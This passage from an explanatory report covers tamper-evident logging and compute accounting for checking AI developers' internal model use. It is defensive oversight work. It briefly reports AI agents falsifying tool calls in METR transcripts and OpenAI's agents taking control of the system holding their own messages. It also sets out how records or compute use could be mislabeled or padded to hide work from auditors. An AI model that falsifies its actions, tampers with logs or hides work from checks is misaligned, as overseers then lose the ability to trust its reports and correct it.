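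| Someone deletes an entry | The record disappears | OpenAI deleted the agents' messages, though presumably only from the working system |
| The entry is false from the start | The record names model A when the job ran model B | Agents falsified tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts METR examined |
| Nobody logs the event | The job runs on a separate engine that keeps no records | One of Anthropic's systems stored no safety labels for eleven months |

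A backdated entry counts as a change, because someone adds it to a part of the log that was already complete.

### Write-once storage and hash chains

Write-once storage, such as a recordable disc or paper, lets a system add data but not overwrite or erase it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer to keep a log that intruders couldn't erase. They point out that only such hardware can prevent deletion, because cryptography can only reveal it. US securities rules let brokers keep their records on write-once storage. But someone can still destroy or replace a disc. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, also note that commercial write-once appliances are secure only if they work correctly.

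A hash chain makes changes visible on ordinary storage. The logging system calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means "followed by" and H is the hash function. Real hash functions are too laborious to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the job number and the token count in units of 100,000, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

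| Job | Tokens | Calculation | Stored hash | Hash if job 501 had 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 15 million | 0 × 37 + 501 + 150 = 651 | 651 | 551 |
| 502 | 2.5 million | 651 × 37 + 502 + 25 = 24,614 | 614 | 914 |
| 503 | 7.5 million | 614 × 37 + 503 + 75 = 23,296 | 296 | 396 |

Suppose someone changes job 501 to 5 million tokens and leaves everything else alone. When the checker recalculates the chain, she gets 551, 914 and 396, none of which match the stored hashes. Deleting job 501 would also break the chain, because job 502's hash depends on it. The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

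The chain does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log. That person could replace the original hashes with 551, 914 and 396, and the log would look consistent. Removing job 503 from the end would also leave a valid chain, ending at 614.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect earlier log entries with a secret key that keeps changing. A trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy of the starting key. For each new entry, the logging machine uses its current key to calculate a code that authenticates the chain so far. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key. Because nobody can reverse the hash, the intruder can't recreate the codes on earlier entries. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from the starting one and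 check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey say the method takes little computation.

The design also lets a checker confirm that nobody has altered an entry she isn't allowed to read, because the machine encrypts each entry before adding it to the chain. Each entry has a type, and the trusted machine can give out the keys for some types only. A regulator could therefore receive the keys to the metadata but not to the text.

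Once an intruder takes over the machine, they control what it logs. The method also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. That assumption is reasonable when an honest company wants protection from intruders, but if the company itself is under investigation, an outsider can't be sure that it didn't keep a copy of the starting key.

### Proving that an entry is still there

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes. It is based on a Merkle tree, in which the system hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses nearly the same structure.

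| Hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f | Entries 1 to 6, one each |
| g | a and b |
| h | c and d |
| i | e and f |
| j | Entry 7 |
| k | g and h |
| l | i and j |
| Root | k and l |

Suppose a checker holds the root and wants to know whether entry 4 is in the log. The developer gives her entry 4 and the hashes c, g and l. She hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the root. If her result matches the root she holds, entry 4 is in the log exactly as she received it. This check is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require her to see any other entries.

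A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. If a checker saved the log's root hash, k, when it had four entries, the developer only has to give her l, the hash of the entries added since. If hashing k and l together produces the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

These proofs stay small as the log grows. A log of a billion entries has 30 levels, so an inclusion proof takes about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. Anthropic's agents made about a billion decisions in August, an average of about 370 a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, so this method is fast enough to log those decisions.

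Crosby and Wallach also put labels into the tree. A developer could mark every entry that involves an unreleased model, and each hash higher up would record whether any entry below it had the mark. If a regulator asked for all the marked entries, the developer could hand them over with proof that it had left none out, without revealing the rest of the log. The same technique lets a developer delete text after 30 days and prove that it deleted only entries of the agreed kind. But the developer has to choose the labels when it creates the log, and a mislabeled entry would pass every check.

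### Depositing the latest hash with an outsider

All of these proofs depend on the checker having a root that the developer can't change. If she gets the root from the developer on the day of her inspection, the developer could have rebuilt the entire tree that morning. The developer can address this by depositing each new root with someone outside the company soon after calculating it.

Laurie and colleagues describe a system that detects tampering in logs of certificates, the files that let a browser check that a website is genuine. Operators of public logs record the certificates and regularly sign each log's latest root, a hash computed from all its entries. An operator could still show different versions of a log to different people, so people who watch the logs compare the signed roots they have received. Two conflicting roots for the same log prove that its operator misbehaved, and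 the signatures prevent the operator from denying it.

A developer could send its roots to a regulator, an auditor or both. One 32-byte root every minute would total only about 17 megabytes a year. The deposits would also expose backdating. If someone wrote an approval on March 20 but dated it March 10 to cover job 501, no root deposited before March 20 would include it.

Regular deposits of roots would have helped METR in August, when it had no independent way to authenticate OpenAI's records. With roots from July, METR could have checked that the files it received matched what OpenAI had logged at the time. It would still have had to trust that OpenAI had logged each transcript accurately.

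An entry can be changed undetected until the next deposit, so deposits should be frequent. Somebody also has to request proofs and check them against the deposited roots. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check it. Checking a few random entries each month would make routine tampering risky.

| Defense | Changed entry | Deleted entry | False from the start | Never logged |
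|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevents it | Prevents it, unless someone destroys or replaces the storage | No help | No help |
| Hash chain held only by the developer | Reveals it, unless someone recalculates the later hashes | Same, but misses entries cut from the end | No help | No help |
| Merkle tree held only by the developer | Same weakness as the chain, though checks are much quicker | Same | No help | No help |
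| Chain or tree with hashes deposited outside | Reveals it for entries made before the last deposit | Same | Fixes the false entry in place | Stops anyone from adding the entry later with an old date |

### Why the mathematics stops there

Hashing a log entry does not check whether the entry is true. If the logging system falsely records that job 501 ran model A, the hash of that entry is as valid as the hash of a true one, and depositing the hash makes the false statement permanent. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that whoever submits an event must be honest at that moment, since a malicious submitter could insert garbage. If nobody logged an event, there is no entry to hash.

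Numbering the entries helps a little. If a central service numbers jobs in sequence, a missing number shows that someone removed a record or failed to write it. A job that never contacts the service doesn't take a number, so it leaves no gap.

Certificate Transparency discourages certificate authorities from leaving certificates out of its logs. Each log returns a signed receipt for every certificate it accepts, and the protocol requires browsers to reject any certificate without one. This works because someone other than the issuer checks the receipts.

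OpenAI's Control Room follows a similar principle, since its inference engines will not serve an unregistered job. But OpenAI runs both the engines and the register, so an outsider would need evidence that every engine enforces the rule and that no other engines exist. Some of that evidence could come from the hardware, and some from comparing the logs with the total computing the developer's chips could have done.

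### Hardware that signs its own statements

To produce an attestation, the processor hashes the machine's startup software and its settings, then signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of software she has already reviewed. Secure boot works within the machine, beginning with code fixed in the hardware. Each program checks the signature on the next one before running it, so a modified program won't start.

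An attested inference engine could make false entries much less likely. If the reviewed software hashed the weights as it loaded them and wrote that hash into every job record, an engineer couldn't label model B as model A without changing the software, which would change the attestation. The checker would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code, and would learn nothing about machines that had sent no attestation.

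Signed telemetry would apply the same idea to readings of power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier depends on these readings for its 98.2% accuracy. Each signature would have to cover a fresh random number from the checker, so that old readings couldn't pass as new ones, and secure boot would have to protect the classifier as well as the rest of the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining problem is hardware security rather than machine learning, which seems right for a developer that owns its data centers.

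More ambitiously, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could sign a general claim, such as that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. The owner or a group of governments could also set rules for the processor to enforce.

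| Hardware defense | What a checker would learn | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of inference software | Which reviewed software started on a machine | Available from commercial clouds, including for NVIDIA's H100 |
| Secure boot | That only approved software can start | Established for ordinary computers; a secured GPU monitor remains a research goal |
| Signed GPU telemetry | That power and memory readings are genuine | Not yet available |
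| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Specific claims about what a chip computed | A proposal |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but concede that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. A regulator writing a rule today could ask for attestation on some machines but would have to do without the last two defenses in the table. None of the four defenses would identify the person who made a request, so that information would still have to come from the access log.

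### Random audits of which model ran

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to check, without special GPUs, whether a company is running the model it claims to run. The method is meant for customers, who might pay for a large model and receive answers from a cheaper one.

The company first publishes a hash of the model it claims to run. For each answer, it records the scores the model gave to candidate tokens before choosing each one, and returns a hash of those scores with the answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then identifies herself after receiving an answer and asks for proof. The company runs the same tokens through a high-precision copy of the claimed model, inside a protected area of a processor that can certify the result, and reports how far the two sets of scores differ.

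The scores never match exactly, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Guo and colleagues found that the difference was rarely large for honest runs but often large for a substitute model. When they substituted a smaller model from the same family, their test flagged 42% to 99% of individual requests, depending on the model and the kind of question. It flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% when the right model ran at reduced numerical precision. They estimate that the test would wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests.

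Low detection rates are enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose a company cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and 3,000 of them have a chance of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. The company has to prove answers to so few requests that the proofs add negligible overhead, and recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less.

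The method doesn't carry over easily to internal use. Guo and colleagues assume that the company cheats to save money, and they exclude a company willing to spend more computation on hiding what it does. A developer concealing an unreleased model might well do that. They also assume cheating on at least 10% of requests. If one request in 1,000 ran the wrong model, and each of those had a 1% chance of being detected, the auditor would need about 300,000 requests for the same 95% chance of catching the developer. She can also test only an engine that responds to her requests.

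A regulator could adapt the method to check logs, though nobody appears to have tried this. She would pick inference-job records at random and ask the developer to prove that the weights named in each record produced the stored output. This would test for records that name the wrong model, which a hash chain cannot do. The developer would have to deposit hashes of the scores when each job ran and keep the scores until the audit. Guo and colleagues give a figure of about 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open models. At that size, 30,000 agents writing at the rate assumed earlier would generate 130 terabytes of scores a day. Keeping a week's worth would cost about $23,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices.

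### Recording an action before it happens

Most systems write a log entry after the event, so a crash or a changed setting can leave the event unrecorded. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) describes CORDE, a system that writes the entry first. CORDE is for services that process users' prompts inside protected machines so that the provider can't read them. An AI agent often has to send out some of the information in those prompts, for example to search the web, and the provider may need some for safety monitoring.

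CORDE keeps users' data inside the protected machine by default. Before releasing any of it, the machine sends a separate set of protected machines a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. It can release the data only after those machines confirm that they have stored the record in a log.

Users can read the records that concern them. The log numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. Attestation lets users check that both sets of machines run the expected software. Users also check that the log they are reading has the same key as the one their agent writes to, since a provider could otherwise show them a different log.

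Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, with an agent that made frequent calls to outside services. The average task took 0.44% longer with CORDE's records than without them. The services received 13,402 requests, and each one matched a record. This is strong evidence that the mechanism works when the software runs as designed, though the researchers note that their tests are not a formal proof. The agent wasn't very good at the tasks and failed most of them with or without CORDE.

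The design still requires trust in the hardware manufacturer and in whoever reviews the code. It also doesn't guarantee that the log survives. If enough machines fail at once, users get an error instead of their records, and they may not be able to tell whether the cause was an accident or a cover-up. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid tampering that users could detect, because the provider would lose their trust.

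When a company uses its own models, it is both user and provider, so a regulator or auditor would have to read the log in the user's place. The inference engine could refuse to start a job until an outside log had confirmed the entry. Control Room already makes engines wait for permission, and an outside log would add a record that OpenAI couldn't edit. In tests, CORDE's log stored about 877 records a second, more than twice the average rate of decisions by Anthropic's agents in August. As with attestation, though, the rule would apply only to engines that run the reviewed software.

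### Who could tamper with the logs

Management has the strongest motive to hide a rule violation, since the company would face the penalty. It can also change what the systems log and how long they keep it, which is easier to defend later than editing old entries. But executives rarely administer servers, so they would need engineers to do the work and keep quiet, which is risky at companies whose staff talk to reporters.

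An individual insider might want to hide the theft of weights, unauthorized use of a model or an embarrassing mistake. Administrators of the logging system have the easiest access to the logs, and they may also run the models. A company can guard against a lone insider without outside help by having a separate team run the logs.

AI agents with system permissions are a newer problem. OpenAI's agents gained control of the system that held their own messages. An agent might destroy a log without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old files because a disk is full. The falsified tool calls suggest that the log should take each command from the software that executes it, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

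| Who might tamper | Access | Defense that doesn't depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Logging policy, budgets and staff | A copy or a deposited hash outside the company |
| An insider | Servers and administrator accounts | A separate team, with its own credentials, that runs the logs |
| An AI agent | Whatever its permissions allow, or it manages to obtain | A log server that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, on a system the agent can't reach in any other way |

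Only the outside copy protects against all three. Schneier and Kelsey observed in the 1990s that a logging machine with a fast, reliable and always available connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there as it is written. They designed their changing keys for machines without such a connection. An AI data center could easily have one, so the developer could send out its logs continuously in encrypted form.

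If only the developer held the encryption keys, losing them would have the same effect as deleting the logs. The developer could divide each key between itself and an independent party, so that neither could read the text alone, and lodge a sealed backup of its own part with a court or notary. Two outside holders would be safer than one, because the developer might be an important customer of either. Crosby and Wallach similarly require at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

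The outside machine should also raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. Each engine could send a short signal every minute, even when idle, so that a missing signal would reveal a crashed logger or a changed setting the same day. Anthropic's missing safety labels went unnoticed for eleven months, and a similar alarm for the labels would probably have caught the problem in the first week.

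## Checking usage logs against total compute

Compute accounting can reveal jobs that a developer never logged, because those jobs still occupy accelerators. A checker who knows how many accelerators the developer has and how busy they were can add up the logged jobs and see whether they explain all that activity. Unlogged work appears as the activity left over. A tamper-evident log would not reveal these omissions, because it depends on someone having written an entry.

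Measured in accelerator-hours, the remainder is

R = N × T × u − D,

where N is the number of accelerators, T is the number of hours in the period, u is the share of that time in which the accelerators were busy, and D is the total for all declared jobs. The checker has to get N and u from someone other than the developer. Otherwise the developer could always make the accounts balance by entering unlogged work as idle time.

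*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies do a version of this. They would estimate the operations in each customer's jobs from the chips, time and speed, much as in the earlier compute budget, then check the total against the billed accelerator-hours. The proposal targets customers who might evade export controls, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer's own staff.

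### A month's accounts for 200,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer has 200,000 accelerators, like the site in the earlier power estimate, and declares the following for a 30-day month.

| Use | Accelerators, on average | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90,000 | 64.8 million | 45% |
| Customer inference | 60,000 | 43.2 million | 30% |
| Internal inference | 10,000 | 7.2 million | 5% |
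| Idle | 30,000 | 21.6 million | 15% |
| Failures and repairs | 10,000 | 7.2 million | 5% |
| Total | 200,000 | 144 million | 100% |

If outside measurements show that the accelerators were busy 80% of the time, they ran for 115.2 million accelerator-hours, which matches the total declared for training and inference. If the developer had left a project out of its declaration that kept 20,000 accelerators busy all month, the checker would find a gap of 14.4 million accelerator-hours and could demand an explanation.

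Her measurements won't be exact, though. If her figure for busy time is wrong by 3% of the site's total, 4.3 million accelerator-hours could go unexplained, the equivalent of 6,000 accelerators running all month. At ten agents per accelerator, the middle estimate in the earlier power calculation, they could serve 60,000 agents, twice the number on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The low and high estimates give 6,000 and 300,000 agents.

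An error of 6,000 accelerators is about 7% of the accelerators declared for training but 60% of those declared for internal inference, so the method is much better at exposing a hidden training run than at checking internal use. The checker would need an error below 1.5% to rule out 30,000 hidden agents. Ruling out 1,000 would require an error below 0.05%, which is probably finer than the electricity meter can measure.

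Busy time is especially hard to estimate from power readings because idle accelerators draw power too. With the earlier figures of 1.5 kilowatts for a busy accelerator and 0.5 for an idle or broken one, the site would average 260 megawatts. A 3% error in that reading would be 7.8 megawatts. Each secretly busy accelerator draws only 1 kilowatt more than an idle one, so the error could hide 7,800 of them.

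A developer could also list working machines under failures. An inspector can check this with little effort by examining a random sample of the listed machines in person.

### How much computing each job needed

A developer could also report that a job took 10,000 accelerators when it took 9,000, and use the other 1,000 for something else. To catch this, the checker has to estimate what each job should have needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so.

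The first is to assume the developer ran each job efficiently. The checker calculates how many operations the job required and divides by the number an accelerator can perform in an hour at the best efficiency achievable on such work. Suppose the declared training required 1.17 × 10²⁶ operations. An accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 50% of that speed, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training needed about 65 million accelerator-hours, which matches the declared figure.

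But if the developer's engineers had actually reached 52% of peak speed, the training would have taken 62.3 million accelerator-hours. That would free 2.5 million accelerator-hours, or about 3,500 accelerators for the month, enough for 35,000 agents at the middle estimate. Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak speed varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A 3% error in the accounts therefore looks optimistic.

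The checker could protect herself by assuming a very high efficiency, but then an honest developer with slower software couldn't account for all its compute hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer improve its software. That might work between governments, but a regulator could hardly do it for one company without its competitors objecting.

The second method estimates the number of operations from power readings. It suits inference better than training, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory, and the repeats use power without adding to the declared work. The method still needs an estimate of the energy per operation, which depends partly on the operator's choices, as the measurements on A100 chips showed.

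The third method checks whether the chips' power use follows the pattern that the declared jobs should produce. Kimpson tested this idea on a small scale with a detector that learned declared work from one GPU's supply current. A little undeclared work in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold could make the detector miss later undeclared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the detector missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with inference.

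To find the fault, a checker would have had to test the detector with disguised training as well as ordinary training, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

### What the main proposals assume

Every version of compute accounting needs a trustworthy chip count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. For rented chips, the provider's billing records already give the count.

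Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about agreements between countries. In their July 2025 working paper they propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical quantities
- programs for whistleblowers
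- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Compute accounting with meters belongs to the third layer. Inspectors would establish the chip count by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also expect that keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. They concede that small deployments could hide within the sensors' margin of error, which is the problem with the 6,000 accelerators above.

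*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposes two schemes that would let a data center's operator prove what its machines had run without revealing the details. In one, security features in the chips hash the code and data they process. In the other, special network hardware hashes all the traffic. The operator later sends the original data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks that the data matches the hashes and that the work followed the rules, without either side seeing the other's secrets.

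Both schemes assume that the two sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously. Satellite images and intelligence would help find undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately make several worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers. Small sites would therefore need monitoring too, which would also help track internal inference, since a developer can already spread it among them. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

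Petrie and colleagues propose that the second processor sealed in with each AI chip issue a signed "receipt" recording what data the chip had processed and how. If three chips contributed to one result, the system would add up their receipts and report only the total number of operations. Inference would produce receipts too, so a developer could show that its receipts added up to the full capacity of its data centers. The processors could also confirm which chips had been idle or switched off.

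This would largely remove the uncertainty about busy time. But a chip without the extra processor issues no receipts, so the checker would still need an outside count to learn whether the developer owned any. Petrie and colleagues describe these uses as rough sketches. One open problem is how to stop a developer from doing some of the computation elsewhere and passing off the result as ordinary training data.

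| Proposal | Evidence of what the chips did | Assumption about the chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, third layer | Power meters and repeats of declared jobs | Inspectors know where the chips are | Needs better sensors and methods |
| Harack and colleagues | Hashes of code and data, or of all traffic | Both sides inspect and monitor all relevant hardware | Some chip features exist; the neutral data center doesn't |
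| Petrie and colleagues | Signed receipts from each chip | Every chip has a sealed second processor | Proposal |

A domestic regulator would have an easier task than rival governments, since it could enter sites, demand sales records and punish false statements. But auditing is still limited. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine internal deployment and see how a company allocates its compute. They define four levels of assurance and say auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

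### Re-running a random sample of jobs

Balanced accounts are worth little if the declared jobs are fictitious. A checker can test them by choosing some at random, obtaining the weights, inputs and outputs, and running them again on machines she controls. If a share *p* of the declarations is false and she re-runs *k* of them, her chance of finding at least one follows the formula used earlier for sampling stored sessions:

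1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of false declarations | Jobs to re-run for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The required sample size depends very little on the total number of jobs, so a billion jobs need about as large a sample as a million. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect at least one of them with 96% confidence.

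The calculation treats all jobs alike, but a developer could put all its hidden work into one very large false job among a million small, correctly reported ones. A checker who picks jobs at random would almost never pick the false one. She should instead pick accelerator-hours at random and re-run part of the job each hour belongs to. If 4.3 million of the 115.2 million declared hours were false, picking 79 hours would give her a 95% chance of including at least one false hour.

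This works only if the developer deposited hashes of the records beforehand and still has the inputs. A 30-day limit on stored prompts would therefore rule out checking jobs from the previous quarter.

Repeating a job exactly is hard because the same prompt can produce different text. Baker and colleagues identify six causes, including the random numbers a model uses to choose its words, the other requests in the batch, and the order in which a chip rounds its results. They suggest a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers or repeating whole batches, and conclude that exact repetition of inference looks feasible.

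Repeating training takes more compute. The checker would train from one saved checkpoint and see whether she arrived at the next. If a training run used 90,000 accelerators and saved a checkpoint every hour, repeating one interval would take 90,000 accelerator-hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need almost four days for it, even at the same efficiency.

A developer could also pad its accounts with jobs that pass the test. Baker and colleagues consider three ways to do this. The developer could declare the same job many times but run it once, add calculations to its code whose results nobody uses, or declare inference whose answers it can predict with little compute. A checker could search for duplicates, inspect the code, and require the model's intermediate results to match as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to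 find. Duplicates could also be hard to judge in internal use, since staff have good reasons to repeat the same evaluation many times.

### When internal work carries a customer label

Suppose the developer in the example really used 15,000 accelerators for its own staff and agents and 55,000 for customers, but declared 10,000 and 60,000.

| | Actual | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 55,000 | 60,000 |
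| Internal inference | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| All inference | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The developer has hidden 5,000 accelerators, enough for about 50,000 agents, and the remainder is still zero. Chip telemetry and power readings can't reveal the swap, for the reasons given earlier, and re-running the mislabeled jobs would produce the expected outputs. Mislabeling is much easier than building a secret cluster because it requires only a false entry in one field. It could happen by accident, for instance if engineers tested a model through an account meant for customers.

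Customers' records could expose a developer that overstated how much compute it used to serve them. At the 500 tokens a second assumed earlier, 60,000 accelerators would generate about 78 trillion tokens in a month, and 55,000 would generate about 71 trillion. The developer would have to explain why it had billed customers for 6.5 trillion fewer tokens than it claimed to have served. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, its revenue would also be $65 million less than its claim implied. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary checks. They warn that a company could forge documents, but inventing a customer that pays $65 million a month would involve banks and outside accountants.

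This check works only when customers pay by the token. Subscribers usually pay a flat fee, and free users pay nothing. If 20,000 of the 60,000 accelerators served free users, the developer could count its internal work as free use without creating a gap in its invoices. The free product is probably the easiest place to hide internal use. The checker could ask for the number of active free users and judge whether the declared tokens per person were plausible, but at a company with hundreds of millions of users, a lot of internal agents would raise that average only slightly.

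Business customers can also count their own tokens, because commercial services return token counts with their answers. The checker could choose customers at random, in proportion to their declared use, and ask for their monthly totals. In the example, about 8% of the declared customer tokens are false. If the developer had assigned them all to invented accounts, 35 picks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one. If it had inflated every customer's figure instead, each customer's own total would be about 8% lower than the declared one, and a few replies would reveal the pattern.

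Small differences would prove nothing, since a customer may not count failed requests or cached tokens the same way. Some customers would also refuse to cooperate or keep no records. Baker and colleagues, who were thinking mainly of how to store sensitive prompts, suggest that large customers keep their own logs and small ones vouch for their use. They would check the identities of a sample of small customers to confirm that they were small. These checks could also reveal that a customer was the developer's own subsidiary.

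Network traffic is weaker evidence. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on a data center's external links that would hash all traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the originals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. When a service sends its answer token by token, as chatbots commonly do, each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. The 5,000 mislabeled accelerators would generate 2.5 million tokens a second, so if the work stayed inside the site, about half a gigabyte a second would be missing from the outgoing traffic. But some customers don't receive answers token by token, and other traffic could hide the gap.

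Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building. If an agent wrote training data for the next model and stored it in the same building, nothing would pass through the device. At best, it would detect the new model when someone moved it elsewhere.

Staff could provide better evidence than any of these instruments. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, the declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who runs a company's agent platform would probably notice if the company declared 10,000 accelerators for internal use when her platform alone used 12,000. To prevent the company from identifying whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that it regularly send many employees to talk privately with the verifier, in a building the verifier controls.

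By one count, GPT-4 had 85 core contributors and Google's Gemini had 712, so a large training run would be hard to keep secret. Far fewer people would need to know about a false label in the usage logs, and perhaps fewer still if AI agents manage the developer's infrastructure.

### Which records can check one another

The table sets out the useful comparisons between the kinds of record that a developer's internal use leaves behind.

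| Records to compare | What should match | What a conflict could mean | Does an outsider hold one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log and inference-job record | Every job has a permission | A job avoided the access service, or one log lost entries | No |
| Inference-job record and content log | Number of tokens | Someone deleted text, or content logging was off | Usually not |
| Inference-job record and code repository | Agents' jobs and the changes they made | An agent ran on an unlogged engine | Usually not |
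| Inference-job record and chip telemetry | Which chips were busy, and with what kind of work | Unlogged work, forged readings, or training entered as inference | Sometimes, if the developer rents its chips |
| Chip telemetry and site power | Total power, after allowing for cooling and other equipment | Forged readings, or chips missing from the list | Yes, the utility |
| All job records and the cloud provider's records | Accelerator-hours | Undeclared work, or chips that sat idle | Yes, the provider |
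| Inference-job record and customers' bills or counts | Customers' tokens | Internal work with a customer label | Yes, the customers |

Agreement in the first three rows is good evidence that no careless engineer or lone insider altered the records, since either would have to alter two systems in the same way. It is weak evidence that management didn't alter them, because management controls both systems.

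Comparisons with outsiders' records are much better for checking how much work took place than what it was for. The utility and the cloud provider can confirm the total, and customers can confirm how much of it was theirs. Subtracting the customers' share gives the best outside estimate of internal use, although the remainder also includes training and any errors in the other figures. To find out what staff asked a model to do, a checker still has to read the content log or talk to the people involved.

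Honest records will also conflict. Two systems may use different clocks, a job may run past midnight on the last day of the month, and a request that fails halfway may count in one record and not the other. A regulator will need to decide how large a gap requires an explanation, but a developer that knows the threshold will know how much it can hide. At this site, a published tolerance of 1% would let the developer hide the work of 2,000 accelerators, or 20,000 agents, every month. The regulator could keep the threshold secret and investigate some smaller gaps at random.

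## What current AI laws require developers to record and keep

A regulator can compare a developer's records only if the developer has kept them. The EU and three US states now have rules for the most capable AI models, and all of these rules address internal use in some way. Only the EU explicitly requires companies to keep logs of what an AI system did, and that requirement seldom covers developers' use of their own models.

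### Four questions about each set of rules

The table shows whether each set of rules covers internal use, whether it requires usage records (access logs, inference-job records or stored text), how long companies must keep records, and who may see them.

| Rules | Internal use | Usage records | Retention | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Only for listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment | Yes, automatic event logs | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
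| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Probably, for the most capable models | No, a description of how the developer uses the model | Ten years for model documentation, five for incident records | The EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, summaries of risk assessments | Five years, but only for text redacted from published documents | State emergency staff with a specific need to know |
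| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No, summaries of risk assessments | Five years, for redacted text | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share reports with other agencies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No, summaries of risk assessments and an annual audit | Rules for audit results | State emergency agency and the auditor; the audit report has to be published |

The state laws apply only to large projects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California and New York use the same threshold for the computing power used to develop a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Both states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

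### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and the organizations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection laws, provide otherwise. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

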